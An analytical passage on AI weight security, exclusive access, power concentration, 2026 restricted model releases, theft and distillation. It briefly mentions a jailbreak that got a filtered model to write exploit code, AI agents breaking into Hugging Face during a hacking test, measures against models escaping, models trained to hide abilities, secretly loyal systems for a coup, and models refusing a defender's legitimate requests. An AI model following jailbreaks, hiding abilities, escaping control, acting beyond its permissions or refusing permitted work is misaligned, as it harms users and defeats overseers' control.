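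He also compared companies with governments. A company has exclusive access to its own new models from the start, whereas a head of state would have to intervene substantially in their development to get such access. But a president can openly claim the right to command military AI, while a company would have to make its systems secretly loyal, and a new test might reveal the deception years later. Armed forces are also likely to use hundreds of specialised AI systems and to inspect them for foreign interference, so one company might find it very hard to control them all.

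Davidson put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, which he called "very made up". He arrived at it by imagining two uncertain steps with a probability of roughly 40% each, though these multiply to 16%. He then wondered whether the answer should be higher because either a company or a president might try. The estimate is useful mainly as a sign that he takes the risk seriously but does not expect a coup. It does not isolate how much of the risk comes from weight security.

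The third premise is therefore much better supported for future models than for present ones. A company with sole access to today's best hacking model has a dangerous advantage, but it still depends on employees, and courts and governments can stop it. Critics can reasonably reply that companies are now designing their security rules for the models they expect to build later.

### How long exclusivity lasts

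Exclusive access ends when someone else can use an equally capable model. The developer may release the model, a rival may build one as good, or a thief may steal the weights and run them. A simple model, which comes from none of the works above, treats exclusivity as lasting until the earliest of these events:

Exclusivity = min(time to release, time to a rival's equal model, time to theft)

In the model, better security delays theft and, for now, is assumed to change nothing else. "Release" here means release of the full ability, so if the public version of an AI model refuses to write cyberweapons, the developer still has exclusive access to that ability.

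Suppose a developer plans to keep a model to itself indefinitely and a rival will catch up in four months. If a thief would take one month to steal the weights, better security that prevents the theft extends exclusivity from one month to four. If the thief would take ten months, the rival catches up first, so better security adds nothing. In the last row of this table, the thief still takes ten months, but the developer has a two-year lead.

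| Rival catches up after | Theft would occur after | Exclusivity without better security | Exclusivity if security prevents theft | Added by security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 1 month | 4 months | 3 months |
| 4 months | 10 months | 4 months | 4 months | None |
| 24 months | 10 months | 10 months | 24 months | 14 months |

Security prolongs a developer's exclusive access to a model's capabilities only if the weights would otherwise be stolen before the developer releases the model and before a rival builds an equally capable one. Exclusivity ends when either of those happens, even if the weights are never stolen.

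Nobody knows in advance when a theft will succeed, so fixed dates exaggerate the contrast. If thieves instead have the same chance of success at every moment, with an average wait of *m* months, and the developer leads its rivals by *L* months, average exclusivity is *m*(1 − e^(−*L*/*m*)) months. With a four-month lead, this gives about 1.0 month if the average wait is one month and 3.3 months if it is ten. Perfect security would add 3.0 months in the first case and 0.7 months in the second. The slower thief still reduces exclusivity a little because the theft might happen early.

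In 2025 Brundage thought that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in building general-purpose language models, so four months is a reasonable assumption. How quickly a model could be stolen depends on who is trying to steal it. A speaker at an event held by the research organisation FAR.AI estimated in *Security* that most leading developers had reached about SL2 and were moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. That would still leave most of them open to a determined state. Jordan, in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly judged that states could almost certainly steal models from any of the three largest developers, while most private individuals could not. The one-month case is therefore most plausible for powerful governments. For less capable attackers, a rival's model or a public release may well come before a successful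 theft.

Even when a developer guards its weights, competitors have other ways to catch up. Distillation requires only a model's answers, and Just Security reports that disclosures in February 2026 documented it on an industrial scale. It quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who considers distillation part of the reason for the rapid progress of Chinese models. Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate its effect but agrees that a developer can hardly prevent it without making its product less useful. Research ideas also spread when employees change jobs, and he doubts that companies can protect most of them without unacceptable drawbacks. Distillation and the spread of ideas shorten the lead that weight security could preserve. A developer that withholds the model altogether also prevents distillation, so it may keep the capability to itself for longer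 than weight security alone would allow.

Security can affect the other dates too. If a developer would have released a model after two months but instead moves it to an isolated network and cancels the release, exclusivity rises from two months to four, even if no thief would have succeeded. All the harm that critics fear would then come from the cancelled release. Strict security can also shorten exclusivity, because it slows the developer's own research. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced for its next model, would reduce a four-month lead to about two and a half months if competitors kept up their pace.

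Competitors may also speed up. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that building AGI first is less valuable to a state when the model is easy to steal, because its rivals will soon have a copy. Better security makes winning more valuable and losing worse, so both sides have more reason to race. If the extra effort helps the country that is behind catch up sooner, it will undo some of the exclusivity that security created.

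Jordan considers the extreme case in which theft is impossible and concludes that the first company or country to build AGI could essentially dominate everyone else. This conclusion also assumes that the leader can make its advantage permanent before a rival builds an equal model, since an equal model would end the leader's exclusivity even without theft.

That is most plausible with the long leads that Forethought expects from automated research or a single government project. Preventing a theft that would have taken ten months extends exclusive access by fourteen months if the lead is two years, but not at all if the lead is four months. Each month of lead also matters more when AI is improving quickly. If the rate of progress doubles, a four-month lead is worth eight months of progress at the old rate. Weight security therefore adds most to exclusivity when exclusive access would also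 be most dangerous.

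## What restricted releases in 2026 show

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each temporarily withheld a leading model, or its most dangerous functions, from most customers. These restrictions are a rough test of the premise that stricter weight security means fewer people can use a model in full. If weight security caused the restrictions, the companies would have given more people access under weaker security.

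At least four causes can restrict access to a model, and they have different effects. A developer that fears misuse by its users tends to offer the public a filtered version as soon as it trusts the filters. A developer that fears theft will keep copies of the weights in few places, and may refuse to serve the model over the internet even to customers it trusts. If a government orders the restriction, access ends and resumes on dates the government chooses. Scarce computing power or commercial interest leads to high prices, usage limits and waiting lists. Several causes can act at once, and companies may not admit to all of them.

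### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, which would be as useful to attackers as to defenders. Anthropic gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, and its terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, which describes the programme, lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*,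 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

Anthropic made this decision alone. According to a footnote in the system card, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks, did not require the restriction, so the policy's rules on weight security were not the reason for it. Anthropic described the obstacle to a general release as a lack of good filters, writing on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards that were strong and precise enough.

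A week later Anthropic released a filtered model anyway. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both launched on 9 June, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch, and it set the filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin. The public got a model of this class nine weeks after the April announcement, once Anthropic was willing to rely on the filters.

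Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview do not fit a fear of theft, because it offered the model through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own, which probably put copies of the weights in more data centres. Limited computing power may have contributed to the restrictions, since the model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about four to five times what OpenAI charged for its best model in June. But Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free usage, so price alone did not keep other organisations out.

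Anthropic's own staff had the widest access. They began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement and fifteen weeks before Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic's risk assessment reported that staff used the model heavily for coding, generating data and other tasks. The partners could use it only for security, so Anthropic had a powerful tool for building its next products that its competitors could not buy. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the launch partners probably had the model before the announcement on 7 April, and that Anthropic therefore owed the public its risk analysis sooner.

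### Two interventions by the US government

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough to comply, so it disabled both models for all customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

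The order cited national security without giving details. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic later found in its own tests that much weaker models could write the same code.

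Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. The government let some US organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, just under three weeks after it was suspended. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. Bove (2026) called the settlement "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig saw an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

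OpenAI faced a milder intervention in the same month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. A person familiar with the request told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

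OpenAI began the limited preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol, which had 20 partners, on 26 June. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a larger government role in a memo to staff, saying that the government was approving access "customer by customer". If the memo is accurate, officials were choosing a private company's first customers, although Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. OpenAI also argued that such a process should not become the norm because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including network defenders. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

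Axios reported that security officials worried that spies, criminals and disloyal insiders would get hold of such models. But limiting a release to fewer customers does little to stop someone from stealing weights from OpenAI's servers. The limit makes more sense as a precaution against misuse while officials test the filters.

The June order also showed how quickly a government can withdraw a model that people use as a service. One letter on a Friday afternoon cut off every customer by the end of the evening. No government could do this to a model that people had already downloaded. The order worked because Anthropic alone controlled the service, and it would have taken the service offline just as fast if the company had guarded the model's weights poorly against theft.

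### The withheld functions of Astra and Argon

By September, OpenAI and Google were giving the public their best models within days or weeks and holding back mainly the functions useful for hacking. OpenAI announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

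The rollout began on 3 September with organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cyber defenders. Paying customers and software developers were to follow within days. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that even this short wait frustrated users, and that Altman apologised for it. The most advanced cyber functions went only to a small group of testers responsible for critical infrastructure, including the US government. Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026) reports that OpenAI would not name the others. OpenAI planned to extend these functions to more defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue, once satisfied that the model would help defenders without encouraging misuse.

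OpenAI protected Astra's weights more strictly than before while selling the model more widely than the critics' argument would predict. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed and reports stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves during training. Better filtering made the wide release possible. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the previous model.

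Security did delay Astra somewhat. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. A spokesperson said the pause and further safety work had delayed the release by a number of weeks. These measures were mainly meant to keep models from escaping and doing damage, although isolated systems are also harder to steal from. They slowed OpenAI's own researchers too, so the delay gave the company less of an advantage than if its staff had kept working as usual while the public waited.

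Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first (*Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Business Today, 2026). Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record its general release to cloud customers on 13 October, but give no reason for the two-week wait. The same day, Google released a "cyber permissive" version for approved members of its Fairwind Program only. Google had launched that programme in September for governments and trusted partners (Flynn, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, 2026). According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, it is meant to give defenders such as healthcare and telecommunications providers time to find and fix flaws before new threats arrive.

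In November, Anthropic still had separate public and restricted versions of its model. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model available only to vetted organisations and a filtered public version, Fable 5.2. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the filters make little difference to ordinary scientists on those tasks. They matter much more in cybersecurity, where Anthropic published results only for Mythos 5.2. But the restricted version had become easier to get. Security teams and life scientists could apply for it through standing programmes, and at $8 and $40 per million tokens, it cost less than a third as much as Mythos Preview had in April.

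### Whether weaker security would have widened access

In none of the five cases does weaker weight security look likely to have given more people access.

| Release | Who had access during the restriction | How long others waited | Who decided | Main cause | Wider access if the weights were less well guarded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic and about 50 partners, later about 200 | Nine weeks, for a filtered successor | Anthropic | Fear of misuse | No |
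| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers, then some US organisations | Just under three weeks for Fable 5 | US government | Government order | No |
| GPT-5.6 | 20 partners | 13 days | OpenAI, at the government's request | Government request | No |
| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions | A small group of testers | No fixed end | OpenAI | Fear of misuse | No |
| Gemini 4 Argon | A restricted group | 13 days; longer for the cyber version | Google | Fear of misuse for the cyber version; unstated for the rest | Probably not |

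Scarce computing power and commercial interest were at most secondary causes of the restrictions, although they limited access in smaller ways. OpenAI planned to limit an especially fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol to selected customers while it added capacity. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after a week they had to pay extra to use it.

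Weight security still made the restrictions possible. If anyone could have downloaded the weights behind Fable 5, offering separate public and restricted versions would have been pointless. But with the weights secure, the companies could choose a wide or a narrow release, and they chose a narrow one because they or the government feared misuse.

Security may also have done little to extend Anthropic's lead. Its staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February. Four months later, on 26 June, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well while producing about a third as much output on ExploitBench, a test of writing code that exploits known flaws. The real lead was probably somewhat longer, because this was OpenAI's own measurement on a single test, and Sol did not produce a complete attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers by itself. Even so, only a theft within those few months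 would have ended Anthropic's exclusive access sooner.

Anthropic's training delay and release pause of late November fit the critics' argument better. Customers kept the models they already had, but if Anthropic finishes a stronger model and uses it only internally during the pause, its security work will have helped widen the gap between its staff and everyone else. Anthropic cited both safety and security, so it is hard to tell how much of the pause is due to fear of theft.

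The five cases also involve much weaker security than the critics have in mind. All of these models ran as internet services, which the SL5 draft's isolated network would rule out, so no release so far tests what happens at that level. The cases reveal little about whether exclusive access leads to unchecked power. The restrictions lasted weeks or months and brought commercial advantages and early knowledge of software flaws, far short of the seizure of power that Forethought describes. The table also includes only restrictions that companies announced, so it would miss a model kept secret.

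### Advantages for the chosen firms

Critics of selective access have a good case even if weight security is not to blame. A company on the list can search its own software for vulnerabilities with the best available tool, which competitors off the list cannot use. Two of the Glasswing launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so smaller security companies outside the programme had to compete without Mythos Preview. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. Most of the launch partners were already among the largest companies in their industries, though they included Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals, so Anthropic did not simply favour its allies.

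Outsiders often cannot find out why one organisation got access and another did not. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* notes that when Google announced an earlier restricted model in July, it published no selection criteria and no date for a general release. Google was already using that model on the code of Chrome, Android and YouTube. OpenAI decides which defenders it trusts and, according to Forlini, also regards sales to them as a critical source of revenue. It might reject applicants because they are risky or because they would be poor customers, and without published criteria, outsiders could not tell which.

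The filters on public versions can also block people with an urgent and legitimate need. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its defence, but they refused to help, so it turned to an open-weight Chinese model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders had also faced frequent refusals, and that OpenAI responded in August with a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 for defenders it had vetted. Advance vetting helps organisations that expect an attack but is of little use to those that first need the tool on the day they are attacked.

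The conditions of access also give the developer information about its customers. Anthropic keeps 30 days of data from users of its Mythos models by default to look for misuse. If a company uses the models to search its own code, that data could include descriptions of flaws the company has not yet fixed. Anthropic is developing a way to run the checks on data that stays with the customer, and some vetted security customers can already use the models without having their data kept.

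Restricted access also makes a developer's claims hard to check. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software. Nobody can safely publish a flaw until it is fixed, and most independent researchers could not run the model. These limits would make it easier for a company to exaggerate its product's abilities. Anthropic's claims did receive some outside scrutiny, because it published a long account of its tests and gave the model to government bodies and other outside testers, but it chose most of the people who could dispute those claims.

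### The case for giving defenders a head start

Developers answer that an early release to everyone would have helped attackers more. A flaw is most dangerous between its discovery and its repair. If defenders search first, they can fix many flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. In June, Anthropic expected that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The company therefore wanted software makers to use their temporary head start.

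A short list can also protect many people. When the maintainer of an operating system fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including the maintainer's competitors. Anthropic chose partners partly for this reason. It estimated that, for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. By then the first 50 or so partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The benefit to other people is a strong reason to give the maintainers of widely used software access first, but a much weaker reason to include a company that mainly protects itself.

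The list still included only a small fraction of those likely to need access. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, the roughly 200 Glasswing partners were one in a thousand. The rest relied on the partners to fix shared software and had to find the flaws in their own systems with weaker models.

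The head start was also shorter than Anthropic expected, if OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol are a fair guide. OpenAI previewed that model less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the two had similar results on one test. OpenAI also put filters on its model, so the preview did not immediately give attackers the same capabilities, but defenders had to rely on the caution of a second company, and soon of a third.

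How much the delay achieved depends on repairs, which Anthropic acknowledges have become the bottleneck. Models now find flaws faster than people can confirm them, report them and distribute corrected software. Restricting a model for another month is useful if the partners repair many flaws in that time. If they only find more flaws without repairing them, other organisations go without the tool and gain little protection. The number of flaws repaired would therefore measure the programme's success better than the 10,000 found.

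## The reply from theft and proliferation

A head start for defenders lasts only until attackers have an equally good model, and stolen weights could end it suddenly. Supporters of weight security use this point to answer critics. They argue that weak security would give a powerful model to whoever can steal it, most plausibly a state with enough computing power to use it, rather than to the public, and that the thief would not have to keep the developer's safeguards. The spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, by theft or otherwise, is called proliferation.

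According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, an adversary that steals a leading model could erase years of technological advantage and worsen a race between countries. The thief could also remove the model's safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version widely. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to release their models safely.

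The reply does not depend on trusting the developer. The developer has a guardrail-free model whether or not anyone steals it, so theft raises the number of holders from one to two. The two may restrain each other, or each may threaten everyone else.

### A state, a criminal group and an insider

A major state could do the most with a stolen model because it has the data centres to run thousands of copies and the specialists to retrain them. It would also have good reason to hide the theft, so neither its own citizens nor the developer's critics could use the model.

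Theft by a state could still restore a balance between countries. A government that hoped to overpower a rival with better cyberweapons would face a rival with the same ones. But Forethought mainly warns that a few people could take over their own country, and a copy of the model in a foreign intelligence agency does little to help the courts, legislators and employees who would have to stop them. The leaders of the country that stole the model could also use it to tighten their control at home. Power might then become more concentrated within both countries, even though neither could dominate the other.

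In an online debate among people who work on AI safety, one participant argued that a small criminal group that stole a model would pose little danger, because dangerous uses would take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power, which is hard to buy in secret. Another replied that a group seeking instructions for a biological weapon would need very little computing power and could discard the model afterwards.

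Each could be right about a different crime. Training a better model or attacking thousands of networks at once takes a data centre, but writing instructions for making a weapon does not. At the price Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview in April 2026, ten million tokens of output, or about 7.5 million words, would cost $1,250. The group would still have to obtain the materials and make it. The theft would do little to check the developer's power in either case, since criminals have no interest in protecting the public from it. They might also sell copies to others.

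The reply is weakest when an insider publishes the weights, because the public would then get the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for handling advanced AI as a matter of national security, warns that some employees might do this because they believe in unrestricted access to technology, and others because they believe AI systems should be free. Universities, rival companies and small countries could run the model if they had the hardware, so publication would disperse power more than any other kind of theft.

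A public leak of the weights would have effects similar to a deliberate release, except that the developer would have had no chance to remove dangerous abilities first. Either would give the model to terrorists, and nobody could recall it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think that publishing weights that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival superpower. Someone who fears a coup more than a terrorist attack might disagree.

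These differences affect how much security a developer needs. RAND's SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, while stopping a determined state requires SL4 or SL5. Critics worry most about isolated networks and very short lists of authorised staff, which are mainly features of those higher levels. A developer could therefore protect its weights from terrorists and leakers without adopting the measures most likely to concentrate power.

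### The evidence on stolen weights

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. They evidently did not count the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models, which RAND had mentioned. Intruders had breached other systems at leading AI companies, such as Microsoft's email. The large cases that companies and US agencies made public in 2026 involved copying a model from its answers, which requires no access to the weights.

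The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no state has stolen a model. A state that copied the weights would leave the originals in place and keep quiet, and the developer might never notice or might not want to admit it. Research cited by Bengio and colleagues also suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The record is more reassuring about insiders publishing weights. If an insider had published those of a leading model, outsiders would know, because they could download them.

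The best-known insider case involves secrets other than model weights. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* describes the charges against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Prosecutors allege that between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded over 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies. The files are believed to have covered Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. Ding had pleaded not guilty when the article appeared.

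Google detected unauthorised uploads only in December 2023, seven months after the period covered by the indictment ended. Another employee had been scanning Ding's badge so that he appeared to be at work while he was in China. If the allegations are true, one employee could remove valuable secrets for a year without being detected. Weights would be harder to remove this way because they fill terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to notice than a thousand documents.

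### Copying a model through its answers

Weight security does not stop distillation. A company can send many questions to a stronger model, record the replies, and train its own model to produce similar text. If it can, it also records the intermediate reasoning, which shows how the stronger model reached each answer. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but most prohibit competitors from distilling them.

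In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports on a later Anthropic document that names seven Chinese companies and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the February total. To make Claude reveal its reasoning, Alibaba's operators allegedly added a fixed instruction to every request.

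In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They allege that six companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, connecting through cloud providers and a grey market of intermediaries to evade restrictions on Chinese users. The agencies claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and has greatly reduced the time and money they need to train a leading model.

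The accusers have commercial and political interests in these claims, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, gives more independent support. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. But it noted that distillation is not illegal, and that it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

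Distillation is also a poor way to obtain abilities that the public version withholds. If a filter stops a model from writing a cyberweapon, the copying company has no answer to train on. According to Infobae, the Chinese company Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, but found its defences too difficult to get past and turned to an older model. A thief with the weights could remove such restrictions. Weight security therefore matters most for dangerous abilities that developers withhold from the public, and much less for ordinary programming or writing.

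Distillation can spread ordinary abilities to the public as well as to competitors, because some of the accused companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights of their models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models several months behind the best proprietary ones. Nobody knows how much distillation helps open-weight models keep up.

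Developers can make distillation harder, but only by changing the service they offer. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports Anthropic's claim that, on early evidence, new safeguards cut the data taken by distillers by 90% to 99%. Anonymous sources said the Chinese companies then turned to OpenAI's Astra, whose defences were weaker. That account is unverified, but copying plausibly shifts to the least protected model, and weight theft might too. OpenAI separately reported disrupting a campaign of more than 15,000 users. It linked a core group of them to Moonshot, which has previously denied building its models through distillation.

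These defences can also affect honest customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so a customer suspected by mistake could receive worse answers without knowing it.

### How theft could shorten a leader's margin

Theft could matter far more once AI can do most AI research, because a stolen model would then help the thief build a better one. A participant in the online debate illustrated this with a leader and a rival, which could be companies or countries. The leader has a model that automates 90% of AI research. At full speed, the leader needs four months to train a much better model and four more to train a superintelligent one, meaning an AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. The rival has a fifth of the computing power, so each step would take it 20 months from the same starting point.

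The leader would finish in 8 months and the rival in 40, so the leader would not need to worry if everyone knew these numbers. But the leader does not know how quickly the rival can work. Its 80% range for each of the rival's steps runs from 5 to 80 months, so if the rival steals the model, the leader cannot safely count on having more than 5 months.

Without the theft, the rival would first have to build an equal model, which would take about 18 months, with an 80% range of 12 to 24. At the low ends of the 80% ranges, the leader would have 12 months before the rival caught up and 5 more before the rival reached superintelligence, or 17 in all. Theft would cut this margin to 5 months. The true times could be shorter than these low-end figures.

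With 17 months, the leader could use just over half of its computing power for safety research and still finish before the rival's earliest date, assuming progress slows in proportion. It would also have a year longer to negotiate with the rival, develop ways to check each other's promises and agree on how to share benefits and power. With five months, it could not be sure of finishing first even at full speed. If both sides thought losing was almost as bad as extinction, they would have a strong reason to neglect safety.

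However, the five-month figure seems too low because it is the fastest time for only one of the two steps the rival has to complete. The table shows the original margins and the margins if both steps take five months. The computing power available for safety is the share the leader could divert and still finish within the margin.

| | Weights stolen | Weights secure |
|---|---|---|
| Rival has an equal model | At once | After 12 months at the earliest |
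| Margin in the original example | 5 months | 17 months |
| Computing power available for safety | None | 53% |
| Margin counting both steps | 10 months | 22 months |
| Computing power available for safety | 20% | 64% |

The leader loses 12 months to a theft in both versions, so the main argument still holds. But in the corrected version the leader can still expect to finish first after a theft, by two months, so it has less reason to panic. It could still lose if its research went badly, since it thinks each of its steps might take eight months.

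How much of its lead the leader loses to theft depends mostly on how soon the rival could have built an equal model by itself. The example assumes that this would take at least 12 months. If the rival could do it in 4, theft would shorten the lead by only 4 months, and the original margin without theft would be 9 months instead of 17. The leader could then divert only 11% of its computing power to safety. Today's open-weight models lag by only a short time, which suggests that 4 months may be closer to present conditions, although automated research could give a future leader a much longer lead.

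The additional time also prolongs the leader's exclusive access. A leader could use it to make its model safer, or to gain power that nobody could later take back. The source of the example acknowledges this and expresses much more concern about a leader that works in secret. It predicts that if the world learned of the leader's progress almost as it happened, the leader would face enormous pressure to negotiate and share power. The example is therefore a good argument for combining weight security with disclosure, but a much weaker one for security alone.

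### Whether security makes rivals race harder

Another participant in the debate argued that security could make a race worse by leaving each side unsure of what the other has. Suppose two countries have equally good models, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is substantially ahead. If falling behind would be disastrous, 30% is enough to justify spending more. Each country then sees the other spending more, worries more and raises its own spending again. Countries that can count each other's nuclear weapons have less reason to do this. On this view, the ability to steal a rival's model gives a country a crude way to check what the rival has.

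The comparison with nuclear weapons has serious weaknesses, as its author pointed out. An inspector who counts warheads gains no weapons by doing so, whereas a thief who copies a model can use it. A country with more warheads can build new ones only slightly faster, but a model that automates research can greatly speed up work on its successor. Extra warheads also add very little once a country has several thousand, while a country that steals a powerful model and does not improve it may soon fall far behind one that does. Theft might therefore reassure a rival about where it stands now while giving it the means and a reason to speed up.

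A leader could instead let its rival test the model through a restricted service without handing over the weights. But the leader could connect the rival to a weaker model, or train its best model to hide its abilities. The participant who defended theft accepted that access would provide much of the same benefit if the rival could verify that it was using the leader's best model. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether this verification is practical.

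Security also makes winning more valuable, which gives countries another reason to race. The participant who raised the problem of visibility thought this effect was real but smaller.

The reply was that strong security will arrive eventually, so the important question is when. Suppose a company builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, undeterred by the risk of theft because its reasons are commercial, and China steals the model. The US government then imposes strict security on the company. Later models are safe from theft, but China's research has already accelerated, and the United States races to stay ahead. If strict security had been ready before the first theft, the United States would have had a longer lead and a better negotiating position.

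This reply fails if developers never become secure against major states. The critic thought they probably never would, since almost nothing built with modern computers is that secure. In that case, a large effort on security would mostly delay theft. The delay could still be useful, but nobody could plan on a long exclusive lead.

Recent events suggest that powerful research models may arrive before the security to protect them. Anthropic says it has met its threshold for automated research but does not claim to have SL4, and SL5 is still years away. A developer could pause while its security catches up, but a delay of a few weeks, like the one Anthropic announced, would be too short to build the defences in the SL5 draft.

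### Stopping terrorists without blinding rival states

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security strong enough to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders, but not the most capable states. Their case for nonproliferation resembles the one for guarding enriched uranium, since even rival powers don't benefit if terrorists get a weapon of mass destruction. These powers could therefore all protect their weights against such groups, and also track advanced AI chips so that a thief would have trouble finding hardware to run a stolen model.

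They think protection against superpowers is implausible and would demand too much. It could take years of intense work and would require companies to exclude many researchers. By their account, Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies, and many of the others would struggle to get security clearances. Those who remained might have to move to an isolated site. The excluded researchers could take their skills abroad, which would weaken the country the security was meant to protect.

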